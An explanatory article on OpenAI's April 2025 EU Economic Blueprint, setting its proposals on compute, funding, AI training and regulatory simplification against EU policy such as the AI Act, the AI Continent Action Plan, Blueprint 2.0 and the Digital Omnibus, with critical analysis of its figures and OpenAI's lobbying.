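# OpenAI's EU Economic Blueprint of April 2025

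## Europe and OpenAI in early 2025

The EU Economic Blueprint is a set of policy proposals for the European Union that OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, published in April 2025. In it, OpenAI urged the EU to expand its computing capacity, create a €1 billion fund for pilot projects, train 100 million people in basic AI skills and simplify its digital rules. The EU was already working on all of these subjects. Its law on artificial intelligence was taking effect in stages, and its public supercomputers were taking on AI work. In February, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission (the EU's executive), had announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI.

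### Compute, training and inference

Much of the argument is about compute, the processing capacity that AI models need, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT by running enormous quantities of text through thousands of chips for weeks, adjusting each model's internal numbers until it predicts the text well. Models also need compute for inference, when a data centre runs the finished model to respond to a user, for example by translating a photographed letter. Every request requires inference. The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) describes a smaller step between training and inference, called fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts a trained model to a specific task using a smaller dataset.

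A company can train a model wherever land and electricity are cheap, as long as the chips are close to one another, because no user is waiting for the result. Inference usually happens while someone waits for the answer. Light in optical fibre covers roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a data centre 6,000 kilometres away adds at least 60 milliseconds to every exchange, and network equipment adds more. This delay, called latency, hardly matters for the translated letter, since the model takes far longer than that to write its answer. It matters more in a spoken conversation, on a factory floor, or when a program has to query a model dozens of times in succession. Running inference close to users therefore has a real technical benefit, but its size depends on what they are doing.

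### The Draghi report and the AI Act

In 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on European competitiveness. The Commission followed Draghi in promoting AI in industries where European firms are already strong, such as pharmaceuticals, aerospace and advanced manufacturing. OpenAI focused instead on his criticism of regulation, and when it announced the Blueprint it cited him for the view that Europe's regulatory environment is often too complex. PYMNTS's *AI Regulations* reports that the Blueprint itself repeats Draghi's description of the accumulated rules as "a drag on European competitiveness".

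The most prominent of those rules was the AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024. Von der Leyen, in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, presented it as one set of safety rules for 450 million people in place of 27 national ones. Any company that serves European users must comply, American companies included. The Commission calls the Act risk-based and says that it imposes requirements only on high-risk applications, meaning certain uses in fields such as employment, health and law enforcement. This is too simple. The Commission's own timetable also includes outright bans, transparency duties and separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, which can serve many different tasks. In April 2025 the timetable stood as follows:

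| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and bans on certain practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on governance and on general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other provisions, including those on high-risk systems and transparency |
| 2 August 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in products that other EU safety law already covers |

(The Action Plan prints 2026 for the first date. This is evidently a slip, since the plan appeared in April 2025 and describes the bans as already in application.)

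In August 2025, within four months of publishing the Blueprint, OpenAI would face new obligations under the AI Act as a maker of general-purpose models. The Code of Practice, a voluntary code through which such companies can show that they meet the Act, was still in preparation. OpenAI had been lobbying EU officials on the Act since at least 2022, when it was still a draft. In September 2024, the company signed the core commitments of the EU AI Pact, a voluntary scheme for companies preparing to comply (OpenAI, 2024).

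Simplification was also on the Commission's agenda before OpenAI asked for it. In the Paris speech, von der Leyen defended the AI Act as good for business and promised to cut red tape. In April the Commission offered fairly mild measures: a help desk for companies, more guidance, and a consultation on where uncertainty about the rules was holding firms back. It left open a "possible simplification" of the Act itself, but argued that the EU should gain experience with the new rules before considering any further AI legislation.

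### Supercomputers, gigafactories and the €200 billion

The EU's plans for compute grew out of EuroHPC, a joint undertaking launched in 2018 through which the EU, its member states and private partners pay for public supercomputers. An AI factory is a centre around one of these machines that gives researchers and firms computing time, data, training and technical help. Start-ups and smaller companies get priority. EuroHPC selected seven AI factories from its first call for proposals, which closed in November 2024, and six more in March 2025. The 13 centres involved 17 member states. Nine new supercomputers and one upgrade were expected to more than triple EuroHPC's computing capacity for AI.

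Von der Leyen called the €10 billion behind the AI factories the largest public investment in AI in the world. The figure covers supercomputing infrastructure as well as the AI factories, and it spans 2021 to 2027, including years before the AI factory programme existed.

At the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, von der Leyen announced plans for AI gigafactories, which would each have about 100,000 advanced AI chips and train the most complex models. The best-equipped AI factories had up to 25,000. She compared the idea to CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva where scientists from many countries share the machines. heise's *OpenAI writes economic blueprint for the EU* contrasts this openness with Stargate, OpenAI's own data-centre project in the United States, which in heise's view would probably benefit only OpenAI.

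The gigafactories were part of InvestAI, an initiative to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for these sites. Of the total, €150 billion came from the EU AI Champions Initiative, a group of more than 60 companies including Airbus, Volkswagen and the French AI developer Mistral. Fortune (2025) reported that international investors had "earmarked" this money for AI opportunities in Europe over five years. InvestAI was to add the other €50 billion. According to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025), the EU's initial contribution would come from existing programmes such as Horizon Europe, which funds research, and the EU budget would take on some of the risk to attract other investors. The €200 billion was therefore a target for total investment, most of it private, and the announcement contained little identifiable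 new money from the EU budget.

The €20 billion was to come from both public and private sources. The Commission spoke of four gigafactories in February and up to five in April, or €4–5 billion each. In April 2026, when the EU had 19 AI factories, PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Continent Action Plan delivers major milestones* still listed the gigafactories as "coming soon".

The Commission's AI Continent Action Plan of 9 April 2025 gathered these projects into one programme and aimed to at least triple the EU's overall data-centre capacity within five to seven years, and to meet the needs of businesses and public administrations by 2035. The Commission wrote that the EU had less capacity than the United States or China and relied heavily on facilities located in and controlled by other regions. Permits and environmental approvals for a data centre often took more than 48 months, and operators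 struggled to find suitable sites and enough power. The Commission promised to propose a Cloud and AI Development Act around the end of 2025, with faster permits for data centres that met standards on matters such as energy and water use.

The Commission conceived the AI factories and gigafactories mainly as places to train and fine-tune models. It expected the private sector to build complementary capacity for inference, which means running finished models. This capacity would come from commercial cloud providers, including small "edge" sites that respond faster because they are close to users. OpenAI would also describe its own compute proposal as a complement to AI factories focused on training.

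The Action Plan also covered the use of AI, which only 13.5% of EU companies had adopted as of 2024. A survey by Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, found that 61% of adult workers would need new skills to cope with AI's effect on their work, but only 15% had received any training in AI tools. The Commission planned an AI Skills Academy, aimed largely at specialists, and courses for workers through a network of regional advice centres. It had also set aside close to €700 million in research and digital funding for generative AI projects in areas from manufacturing to medical imaging, including up to four pilots in public administration.

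### Which document came first

OpenAI published the Blueprint before the Commission published its Action Plan, apparently by two days. A copy of the announcement from the company's blog feed, OpenAI (2025), is dated 7 April. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI lays out its grand AI blueprint for Europe*, reported on the Blueprint on 8 April, the day before the Action Plan appeared. Some of the press dated the Blueprint later. ActuIA gave 14 April, which can't be right because Gülen's article had already appeared.

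The Blueprint came out two days before the Action Plan, so it could not have been a response to the published plan. The overlap between them is not good evidence that the Commission took ideas from the Blueprint either, since the Commission would hardly have written a programme of that size in two days. Both drew on a discussion that had been public for months. OpenAI certainly knew of the February announcements, because the Blueprint welcomes the €200 billion as a step in the right direction. OpenAI (2025) had already said on 7 February, four days before von der Leyen's speech, that an economic blueprint for Europe would follow a series of events in Paris, London and Brussels.

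### OpenAI's European business and its American model

By early 2025 OpenAI had a commercial stake in Europe. In November 2024 it announced its first office in continental Europe, in Paris. By the time of the Blueprint it also had offices in Dublin and Brussels and was about to open one in Munich, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants Europe to build the infrastructure it needs to profit*. OpenAI's *EU Economic Blueprint* (2025) opens by citing half a billion weekly users worldwide and listing European partners. The French drug maker Sanofi was using OpenAI's technology to develop drugs, Spotify was using it to translate content, and Estonia was bringing it into schools. Germany had more developers building on OpenAI's models than any other country outside the United States. OpenAI chose these examples to show benefits to Europe, and they don't indicate how much the company earned there.

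OpenAI modelled the document on its Economic Blueprint for the United States, *AI in America* (2025), published on 13 January. *AI in America* called for national AI rules in place of a patchwork of state laws, faster permits for AI infrastructure in special economic zones, and federal purchase commitments and credit support for building that infrastructure. OpenAI also wanted assurance that developers could train models on publicly available information, and an export policy that would share the most advanced models with allies while restricting adversaries' access.

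The European edition keeps some of the original's sentences almost intact. In January OpenAI (2025) named chips, data, energy and talent as the keys to winning on AI and added that "this is a race America can and must win". In April it named the same four keys and described "a race in which Europe can and must compete". OpenAI calls the economic opportunity "too compelling to forfeit" in both editions. It also warns in both that money will go elsewhere, to China-backed projects in the American edition and, in the European one, to projects that might be backed by regimes that do not share Europe's values.

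The Decoder saw an asymmetry between the two texts, with OpenAI favouring protectionism at home, through strict export controls, and deregulation abroad. This is not quite fair to OpenAI on export controls, since it wanted them for adversaries and wanted easier access for allies, which would presumably include most EU countries. The American text's case for exporting models to allies is more awkward for European readers. One benefit it gave was that allies would be "building AI on US technology" rather than Chinese technology. Three months later, OpenAI offered the EU a plan for AI "by Europe, in Europe, for Europe". The two aims are compatible only if American models running in data centres in Europe count as European AI.

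## What the Blueprint proposed

OpenAI built the Blueprint around four principles. Europe should secure more chips, data, energy and talent. EU rules should be simpler and should not conflict. Businesses, public services and citizens in every region should adopt AI. Developers should build AI responsibly and in line with European values. OpenAI made about 20 specific proposals based on these principles (PYMNTS lists 19) and called four of them "starting points" in its announcement.

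Those four come first in the table, followed by the main smaller ones, as OpenAI announced them and the press described them.

| Proposal | Target | Who would act | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Compute Scaling Plan | At least 300% more computing capacity by 2030 | The EU, and whoever builds the data centres | Not stated |
| AI Accelerator Fund | €1 billion for pilot projects | Not stated; presumably the Commission | Not stated |
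| 100 Million AI Citizens | Basic AI skills for 100 million people by 2030 | Unnamed providers of free online courses | Not stated |
| Youth Digital Agency in AI Initiative | AI applications designed with young people | Developers, schools, youth councils, child-safety groups | The EU |
| Green AI Grid | Carbon-neutral AI infrastructure by 2030 | Authorities that approve energy projects | Not stated |
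| EU AI Data Spaces | Shared data in several sectors by 2027 | The EU and the holders of the data | Not stated |
| AI Readiness Index and Officers | A yearly ranking of member states; an officer in each by 2027 | National governments, for the officers | National governments, by implication |
| AI Literacy Ambassadors | 10,000 by 2030 | Educators, influencers, entrepreneurs | Not stated |
| Tax incentives for AI investment | None given | National governments | National treasuries, in lost revenue |

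The youth initiative was the only proposal for which OpenAI named a funder, the EU. Most of the others would need public money, or at least decisions that only public authorities can make. The Decoder found many demands in the document but "few concrete commitments from OpenAI". In May 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI launches a program to partner with governments on global AI infrastructure* summarised the European proposals under the heading "Europe Expected to Invest—But Not Decide".

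At the end of the Blueprint, OpenAI pointed to its European offices and said it was ready to collaborate on research, provide new tools and work on essential infrastructure. It gave no sum, date or place for any of this. In OpenAI's defence, a policy paper is addressed to governments, and no company could set up an EU fund by itself. But OpenAI already ran a free training platform, OpenAI Academy, and could have promised to train a share of the 100 million people itself.

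### Four times the compute

A 300% increase would quadruple capacity. PYMNTS and the IT company TTMS, in its blog post *OpenAI’s Economic Blueprint for Europe*, both wrote of "tripling" it, which would be a 200% increase. The error matters because tripling was the Commission's own target for data centres.

Fourfold growth in capacity from 2025 to 2030 requires an increase of about 32% a year. The Commission wanted to triple capacity in five to seven years, which requires 17% to 25% a year and would give the EU between 2.2 and 3 times its 2025 capacity by 2030. OpenAI was therefore asking for noticeably more than the Commission. On the press's reading, it would have been asking for a tripling by 2030, which matches the Commission's five-year schedule.

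All this assumes that the two targets measure the same thing, and they may not. The Commission counted data-centre capacity of every kind, which the industry usually measures in megawatts of electrical power. OpenAI wrote only of "computing capacity", and its announcement gave no baseline or unit. None of the detailed press reports gives one either. Gülen took OpenAI's target to cover only inference capacity, which would make the starting amount smaller.

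A government that adopted OpenAI's target as written could not tell whether it had met it, because the 300% increase could refer to computation or to electrical power. If it refers to computation, and new chips did 32% more computation per watt each year, Europe could reach the target by 2030 by replacing its old chips, without adding a megawatt. If it refers to electrical power, Europe would have to build three new data centres for every one it had in 2025 and find the electricity for them.

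Meeting the target would not necessarily bring Europe closer to the United States. Groupe d'études géopolitiques' *Financing Infrastructure for a Competitive European AI* (2025) put Europe's share of the world's computing power for AI at 4%, against 70% for the United States. A later estimate, in Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness*, is 5%. If Europe quadrupled its capacity while capacity elsewhere stayed the same, its share would rise from 4% to about 14%. If capacity in the rest of the world also grew by 32% a year, Europe's share would remain 4%.

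### Why inference

OpenAI wanted the new capacity to have low latency, to be spread across the EU and to suit inference, "as a complement to the AI factories focused on training". There is a good case for this, because the Commission was spending public money mainly on training sites and leaving inference to commercial providers, while AI was getting much cheaper to use. According to Gülen, the Blueprint reported a 150-fold fall in the price of a token (the unit of text by which developers pay) between two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Lower prices tend to increase use, which increases the need for inference.

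The think tank CEPS (2025) later wanted the gigafactories concentrated in regions with plentiful renewable power, and warned that sites of the planned size might have to go where inference was impractical or would need investment in fibre connections. It asked the EU to reconsider using the same sites for both training and inference. This supports OpenAI's wish for separate, distributed capacity, but not the 300% figure.

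The emphasis on inference also suited OpenAI. A company that already has finished models and wants to sell access to them in Europe needs inference capacity there far more than a European training site. European developers would also gain from inference capacity, but they need somewhere to train too, and the public AI factories were one of the few options for start-ups without billions in funding.

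The announcement mentions AI factories but not gigafactories, although von der Leyen had announced the gigafactories two months earlier. The Decoder reports that in the full document OpenAI called EuroHPC and the AI factories positive steps that needed to be accelerated and expanded, and welcomed both the €200 billion for the EU and a separate €109 billion for France. Since €20 billion of the EU money was for gigafactories, this was indirect support for them at most. OpenAI was more definite in July 2025, when it announced in *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* that it had submitted expressions of interest in joining gigafactory consortiums.

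### Energy, data and talent

The Blueprint proposed a Green AI Grid to supply power for AI. The EU would speed up approvals for renewable energy projects and have carbon-neutral AI infrastructure by 2030. According to TTMS, the plan also included modern electricity grids, nuclear power and possibly fusion. Solar farms can be built quickly once permitted, but new transmission lines and nuclear plants commonly take a decade or more, so most of what TTMS lists could not have helped by 2030.

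OpenAI proposed "EU AI Data Spaces" for health, industry, the environment and public data. A data space is a set of common rules and technical systems for sharing data. It can, for example, let researchers use patient records from hospitals in several countries without the hospitals handing over the files. Data spaces were already EU policy. The regulation creating a European Health Data Space had entered into force in March 2025, and heise pointed to similar work in Germany under the federal programme Mission KI. OpenAI added the 2027 deadline and the focus on AI.

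According to TTMS, OpenAI suggested attracting and keeping specialists through an "AI Erasmus" of exchanges and fellowships, more centres of excellence, and a reform of the Blue Card, the EU's work permit for highly qualified non-EU citizens.

### The €1 billion fund

The AI Accelerator Fund was to finance pilot projects "rapidly", provided that they showed clear value to society or the economy. Its €1 billion would equal 0.5% of InvestAI's €200 billion, or about €37 million for each member state. The full sum would cover a fifth to a quarter of one gigafactory, but it could pay for a thousand pilots at €1 million each.

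The idea was only partly new, because the Commission's existing funding of about €700 million for generative AI already covered some pilots. OpenAI's proposal would mainly have added speed, but the company did not explain how to achieve it. Its announcement also leaves open who would choose the projects and whether the money would come as grants, loans or investments.

The closest thing to the Blueprint's proposed fund came in October 2025, when the Commission launched its Apply AI Strategy to promote AI in industry and public services, with about €1 billion in funding. The amount matches the Blueprint's proposal, but this is weak evidence of influence. The Commission had announced the strategy in its Action Plan, only two days after the Blueprint, and the money came from existing programmes such as Horizon Europe, not a new, dedicated fund.

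OpenAI again published its own ideas first, releasing the report *Hacktivate AI* just days before the strategy was due, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating AI adoption in Europe*. It produced the report with Allied for Startups, a start-up association, after a policy workshop in Brussels. The report's 20 ideas included learning accounts, funding vouchers and tax incentives, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s “Hacktivate AI” report urges Europe to cut red tape*. Digital Watch's *OpenAI backs policy push for Europe’s AI uptake* also lists a network of "AI champions" for smaller firms and a European hub for AI in government.

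In January 2026 OpenAI published a second edition, *EU Economic Blueprint 2.0*. It omits the €1 billion fund and the targets of increasing compute by 300% and training 100 million Europeans in AI. It proposes vouchers to help small firms and non-profits pay for AI tools and training, again without specifying a budget or a funding source.

### Training 100 million people

The Blueprint proposed training 100 million people, about 22% of the EU's population, through free online courses in all 24 official EU languages. Training that many between April 2025 and the end of 2030 would mean reaching about 48,000 new people every day. Divided evenly, that is 10,000 learners for each of the 10,000 literacy ambassadors.

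How hard this would be depends on what counts as training, and OpenAI specified only "foundational AI skills". A half-hour video on how to use a chatbot could plausibly reach tens of millions of people. A course that changes how someone works is much harder to deliver on that scale, and people who sign up for free online courses often don't finish them. The Cedefop survey had shown a need for training. OpenAI also wanted schools to teach AI literacy and governments to train the teachers, which is slower but reaches people who would never sign up for a course.

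By October 2025, more than two million people had taken free courses from OpenAI Academy, according to Neowin's *OpenAI unveils 20 point plan to boost Europe's AI adoption*. Even if all of them had lived in the EU, that would have been about 2% of the target. With Blueprint 2.0, OpenAI made its own training commitment in Europe. In *The next chapter for AI in the EU* (2026), it promised to work with the travel company Booking.com to help 20,000 small and medium-sized firms use AI, through free workshops and online sessions in France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Ireland and the UK. If every firm sent five people, the scheme would train 100,000, a thousandth of the original target, and some of them would be in the UK, outside the EU.

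The public programme most like OpenAI's idea is the Union of Skills, the Commission's general plan for education and training. Blueprint 2.0 lists it among the signs of progress since the first edition, but the Commission presented it in March 2025, a month before that edition. OpenAI now also wants every EU worker to have an "Individual AI Learning Account", with a yearly credit to spend on approved courses. EU member states had already agreed on a recommendation for individual learning accounts, covering all kinds of training, in 2022.

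### Young people and trust

OpenAI's fourth principle rests partly on the openly commercial argument that people will not embrace AI widely unless they trust it. Several of the proposals under it are modest and symbolic, such as an annual AI Awareness Day and a prize for responsible innovation modelled on the Sakharov Prize, the European Parliament's human rights award.

The youth proposals have more substance. "Agency" in the Youth Digital Agency in AI Initiative appears to mean young people's say over the technology, not a new public body. People aged 13 to 17 would help design AI applications, for instance in short workshops with schools, youth councils and child-safety organisations. OpenAI also proposed a voluntary EU code for child-friendly AI design. It would bind only the companies that signed it, and those that most need rules for children may not sign.

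OpenAI later launched its own €500,000 grant programme for youth safety and wellbeing alongside Blueprint 2.0. It has since chosen 12 recipients across Europe, the Middle East and Africa, according to OpenAI's *Advancing youth safety in EMEA*, with grants averaging about €42,000 each. The projects include mental health support and AI literacy. These are useful, but they are not the joint design of AI products that OpenAI had asked the EU to pay for.

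### Adoption and the "capability overhang"

The first Blueprint cited a 13.5% rate of AI use among EU businesses. The rate had been 8% in 2023, so adoption was already rising quickly before OpenAI made any proposals. By 2025 it was around 20%, according to the Eurostat data in Blueprint 2.0. Among large firms it rose from 41% to 55% in a year, and among small firms from 11% to just over 17%. OpenAI calls this a growing gap, and the difference did widen from 30 to about 38 percentage points. But small firms were catching up proportionally, since their rate rose by more than half, compared with about a third for large firms.

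In Blueprint 2.0, OpenAI shifted its focus from whether people use AI to how much they get out of it. It calls the gap between what the best models can do and what people use them for the "capability overhang", and considers this Europe's main challenge. A firm that uses ChatGPT only to polish emails counts as an adopter in the Eurostat figures, but it gains little from a model that could also analyse its sales data or write software.

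OpenAI measured the overhang with its own records. When one of its models works on a hard problem, it first generates intermediate text made up of reasoning tokens, and harder questions usually take more tokens. For each country, OpenAI counted the reasoning tokens used by the median active subscriber to ChatGPT Plus, a paid plan for individuals. Worldwide, a user at the 95th percentile used about seven times as many as the typical user. The EU average was 17% above that of the rest of the world, though nine member states fell below the global average. The highest member state was about 40% above the lowest.

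OpenAI also compared these results with the share of each country's population that uses ChatGPT. Lithuania and Latvia score high on both measures. In Poland, Greece and Italy, a smaller share of people use ChatGPT, but subscribers give the models demanding work. In the Netherlands, Luxembourg and Malta, many people use ChatGPT, but mostly for simpler things. OpenAI recognises that part of this pattern may be dilution, because the average falls as more ordinary users join, even if nobody uses AI any less.

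The broader argument, that Europe has more to gain from using AI well than from building the best models, has support in Brussels. *EU's AI envoy tells commissioners to focus on using AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Politico report that the EU's industrial AI envoy had told commissioners to use AI to raise productivity and not to chase American and Chinese models. There is also some evidence of the gains, as Blueprint 2.0 cites a European Investment Bank study that found labour productivity rose by around 4%.

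The usage data are weaker support. They leave out people who use free plans or another company's AI. The number of reasoning tokens also depends on how OpenAI designs its models, and a long chain of reasoning may end in a useless answer. Most importantly, by OpenAI's own measure, the typical European subscriber makes more demanding use of AI than subscribers elsewhere, so the data do not show that Europe is behind. OpenAI also sells AI, so it has an interest in defining the problem as one that more use of AI would solve.

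OpenAI's figures from October 2026 are less favourable to Europe. They count all the tokens that the models produce for business accounts. Webindia123's *OpenAI flags AI adoption gap in Europe* (2026) reports that AI agents, which carry out whole tasks instead of answering single questions, produced more than half of the output for EU firms by the end of September. The number of weekly agent users at small and medium-sized firms had grown more than eightfold since early May, helped by the launch of ChatGPT Work in July. Agents accounted for 85% of output in Lithuania but 22% in Slovenia. These percentages probably overstate agents' share of firms' work, because an agent produces far more text per task than a chatbot does.

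OpenAI also looked at "frontier firms", the 10% of its business customers worldwide with the most output per active user. EU companies made up nearly 10% of them and North American companies around 65%. It is unclear whether the EU share is low, because the report's published findings don't say how many of OpenAI's business customers are in the EU. If about 10% are, EU companies are as likely as others to be frontier firms. However, frontier firms outside the EU produced more than twice as much output per user as those inside it, which does point to a gap. OpenAI recommended making advanced AI tools more accessible and affordable, which it could partly do itself because it sets the prices of its own tools.

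## The Blueprint in OpenAI's lobbying on EU rules

OpenAI can change its own prices, but it needs lawmakers to change EU rules. It was lobbying them well before it published the Blueprint.

### General-purpose models in the AI Act

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply with the AI Act, then a draft, and would stop operating in the EU if it could not. He considered the draft overregulation, according to The Decoder. Two days after his London remarks, he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave.

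The next month, TIME reported that OpenAI had made a more technical case to EU officials in a September 2022 paper, arguing that general-purpose models should not count as high-risk in themselves. In *OpenAI lobbied the EU to avoid harsher AI regulations*, Weatherbed described the changes OpenAI wanted as a way to escape strict safety and transparency obligations.

The dispute was about who should be responsible for what a model does. The draft Act classed AI systems mainly by their use, so software that ranks job applicants was high-risk. A general-purpose model can rank applicants, but it can also write a poem. If lawmakers classed the model itself as high-risk because of its possible uses, OpenAI would have to meet the full requirements whatever its customers used it for. OpenAI wanted the company offering the hiring software to bear those duties. But a small software firm can't inspect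 or retrain the model inside its product, so only the model's maker can fix some of the problems.

In the end, lawmakers divided the responsibility. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, added a separate chapter on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). As OpenAI had wanted, a model is not high-risk merely because it is versatile. But its maker must document it, inform the firms that build on it and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of the most capable models must also test for serious risks and reduce them. The Commission's original proposal of 2021 had no such chapter, so OpenAI ended up with new obligations.

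It is unclear how much the paper contributed. Microsoft and Google had made similar arguments, and in late 2023 France, Germany and Italy pushed for lighter rules on these models, partly to protect European developers such as Mistral.

OpenAI kept lobbying after Parliament approved the Act. In April 2024 its Irish subsidiary listed its work on the law in the German Bundestag's lobby register, under the title *Wettbewerbsfähige Umsetzung des EU AI Acts in Deutschland* ("competitive implementation of the EU AI Act in Germany"). The entry, still current in August 2026, gives innovative and competitive regulation as the goal but includes no spending figure for this work.

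### "Reset and rethink"

By April 2025 OpenAI's tone was friendlier and its request broader. In the Blueprint, OpenAI supported the AI Act's central aim of making AI systems safe and said it had played a constructive part in the law's development. It objected to the accumulation of rules around the Act, counting about 100 technology laws and more than 270 regulators, and called on policymakers to "reset and rethink their current approach to regulating AI".

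In the Blueprint, OpenAI argued that Europe was spending money to promote AI while overlapping and inconsistent rules discouraged people from building and using it. It called this strategy "a house divided against itself", as quoted by PYMNTS. OpenAI said the EU should keep the rules that help AI grow and revise those that do not.

That conclusion goes further than the argument supports. Many of the AI Act's rules exist to prevent harm, such as a biased program rejecting job applicants. A rule can do that well without helping AI grow, and under OpenAI's test it would then be up for revision. OpenAI could answer that protection builds trust, which encourages adoption, but this effect is hard to measure, and a review focused on growth could easily miss it.

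The announcement was more cautious than the full Blueprint. In the announcement, OpenAI asked the EU to simplify "the digital rulebook", harmonise rules and drop "redundant or obsolete proposals". It did not name the AI Act, or mention that it supported the Act and wanted a rethink of how the EU regulates AI.

Two requests in the full document were more specific. OpenAI wanted a "Digital Simplification Package", although heise noted that the EU was probably already discussing changes to the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main privacy law. OpenAI also wanted a single legal form for start-ups by 2026, with the same company law, tax and compliance rules across the EU.

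### What the count of laws shows

Both of OpenAI's numbers match the Draghi report, which counted regulators "active in digital networks" across all member states, an average of ten per country. That description covers telecoms authorities that an AI developer may never deal with. The laws also vary in their relevance to AI developers. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, lists the GDPR, the AI Act and the Digital Markets Act among the most important. The Digital Markets Act binds only companies the Commission designates as "gatekeepers", and OpenAI was not one of them in April 2025.

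The number of laws is also a poor measure of the burden on companies. Complying with the GDPR alone can take more work than complying with a dozen narrow laws, and an EU law that replaces 27 national ones adds to the count but makes compliance easier. A more important difference, which Bruegel points out, is that EU digital laws usually restrict companies in advance to prevent harm, whereas American regulators tend to wait for evidence of it. A company used to American practice could therefore find even a few EU laws burdensome.

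OpenAI's own experience is better evidence of fragmentation. Data protection authorities in several member states had challenged the company, and Italy's fined it €15 million in 2024. All were applying the GDPR, so a shared law does not guarantee consistent enforcement. Part of the problem was temporary, however. The GDPR lets a company with a main establishment in the EU deal chiefly with one lead authority, but OpenAI had no such establishment when Italy opened its case in 2023. It has since based its European operations in Ireland, where the Irish authority takes the lead.

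### Signing the Code of Practice

In July 2025, three months after the Blueprint, OpenAI announced that it would sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose models. The Code, which Meta refused to sign, covers transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to Blueprint 2.0, OpenAI was the first American developer to sign.

Signing was a smaller commitment for OpenAI than it might seem, because the AI Act applied to its models anyway, and a company that didn't sign would have to show compliance another way. According to a commentary in Fortune (2025), about ten companies worldwide were building models capable enough to fall under the safety and security requirements.

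An opinion piece in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) suggested further motives: winning users' trust, heading off other regulation and using one policy everywhere. OpenAI's letter to the governor of California supports the last two. In it, OpenAI recommended that the state treat developers as meeting its requirements if they had signed the EU's Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI therefore wanted fewer sets of rules in both the EU and California, and it used the EU's Code to argue against separate Californian ones.

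### Hacktivate AI

Sixty-three people drafted the 20 ideas in OpenAI and Allied for Startups' *Hacktivate AI* in under four hours, working in seven groups at the Brussels workshop on 23 September 2025. Under the heading "Relentless Harmonisation", one group wanted EU laws to leave member states less room for interpretation and companies introducing AI to have a single contact point.

Another group proposed giving small and medium-sized firms that adopt or develop AI for the first time until 2030 to comply with the AI Act, except in high-risk sectors such as healthcare. The Decoder observed that this would also bring more customers to companies selling AI tools. The delay would have little legal effect and would mainly reassure firms, since one that uses a chatbot to draft invoices, for example, already has few duties under the Act.

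A third proposal would have helped OpenAI more directly. Every EU citizen would receive €100 a year to spend on AI tools, at bulk prices negotiated with providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The group estimated that this would cost about €15 billion and proposed paying for it from the European Social Fund.

The report carries a disclaimer that the proposals are not the official position of either organiser. This is partly fair, since the groups that wrote them included people from SAP, Volvo and several think tanks. But OpenAI promoted the results as building on the Blueprint, and in Blueprint 2.0 it adopted the proposal for individual learning accounts and referred readers to *Hacktivate AI* for more ideas.

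The guests included Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, and three people from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. One of the three was in the group that proposed the grace period. The guest list includes no trade union, consumer association or digital-rights group, although one proposal would have created special AI zones with lighter regulation, where workers would accept more flexible labour rights in return for benefits such as shares.

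### The requests in Blueprint 2.0

OpenAI also answered the Commission's consultation on simplification, and Blueprint 2.0, published in January 2026, refers readers to that reply for further recommendations. Blueprint 2.0 itself asks for a one-year "mission" to align all definitions, classifications and thresholds in EU digital law. This would spare companies some legal work, but the definitions often differ for a reason. For example, the GDPR assigns duties to whoever decides how personal data are used, while the AI Act assigns many to whoever puts a system on the market.

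OpenAI also wants countries to recognise one another's AI safety tests. It already works with government testing bodies in the United States and Britain, so recognition could spare it from repeating similar tests for Europe. But unless the countries first agreed on what a test must cover, the least demanding tester could set the standard for everyone. On child safety, OpenAI prefers using software to estimate users' ages over a general requirement to show identity documents.

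### The Digital Omnibus

By then the Commission had proposed its own changes. The Digital Omnibus of November 2025 consists of two bills, one on AI and one on data, as the EESC's *Digital Omnibus* explains. (The EESC is an EU advisory body representing employers, workers and other groups.) Parliament adopted the AI bill in June 2026. Its main effect was to postpone the rules on high-risk systems, as Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports. Most of the dates that concern OpenAI as a model maker stayed where they were:

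| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for makers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| AI Office's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems in fields such as employment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | August 2028 |

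Of these, the AI Office's enforcement powers matter most to OpenAI, and *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) confirms that they still take effect in August 2026. OpenAI gains from the postponement mainly because customers who build or use high-risk systems have more time to comply.

In Blueprint 2.0 OpenAI had welcomed the easing of deadlines "for local players", but the later dates apply to American companies as well. The best argument for the delay was that standards and guidance were missing, as DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) pointed out. Companies can hardly prepare for requirements that nobody has spelled out. DIGITALEUROPE, a technology industry association, also wanted the EU to use the extra time to examine whether the Act works. The legal scholar Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk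 systems, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). That is a reasonable description of the high-risk rules, which now apply later but still require risk management, data governance and human oversight.

A less prominent change in the Commission's proposal more closely addressed OpenAI's complaint about fragmentation. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the AI Office would supervise any AI system whose provider also made the underlying model. This would include ChatGPT, so OpenAI would answer to one EU office for it under the AI Act instead of to authorities in each member state.

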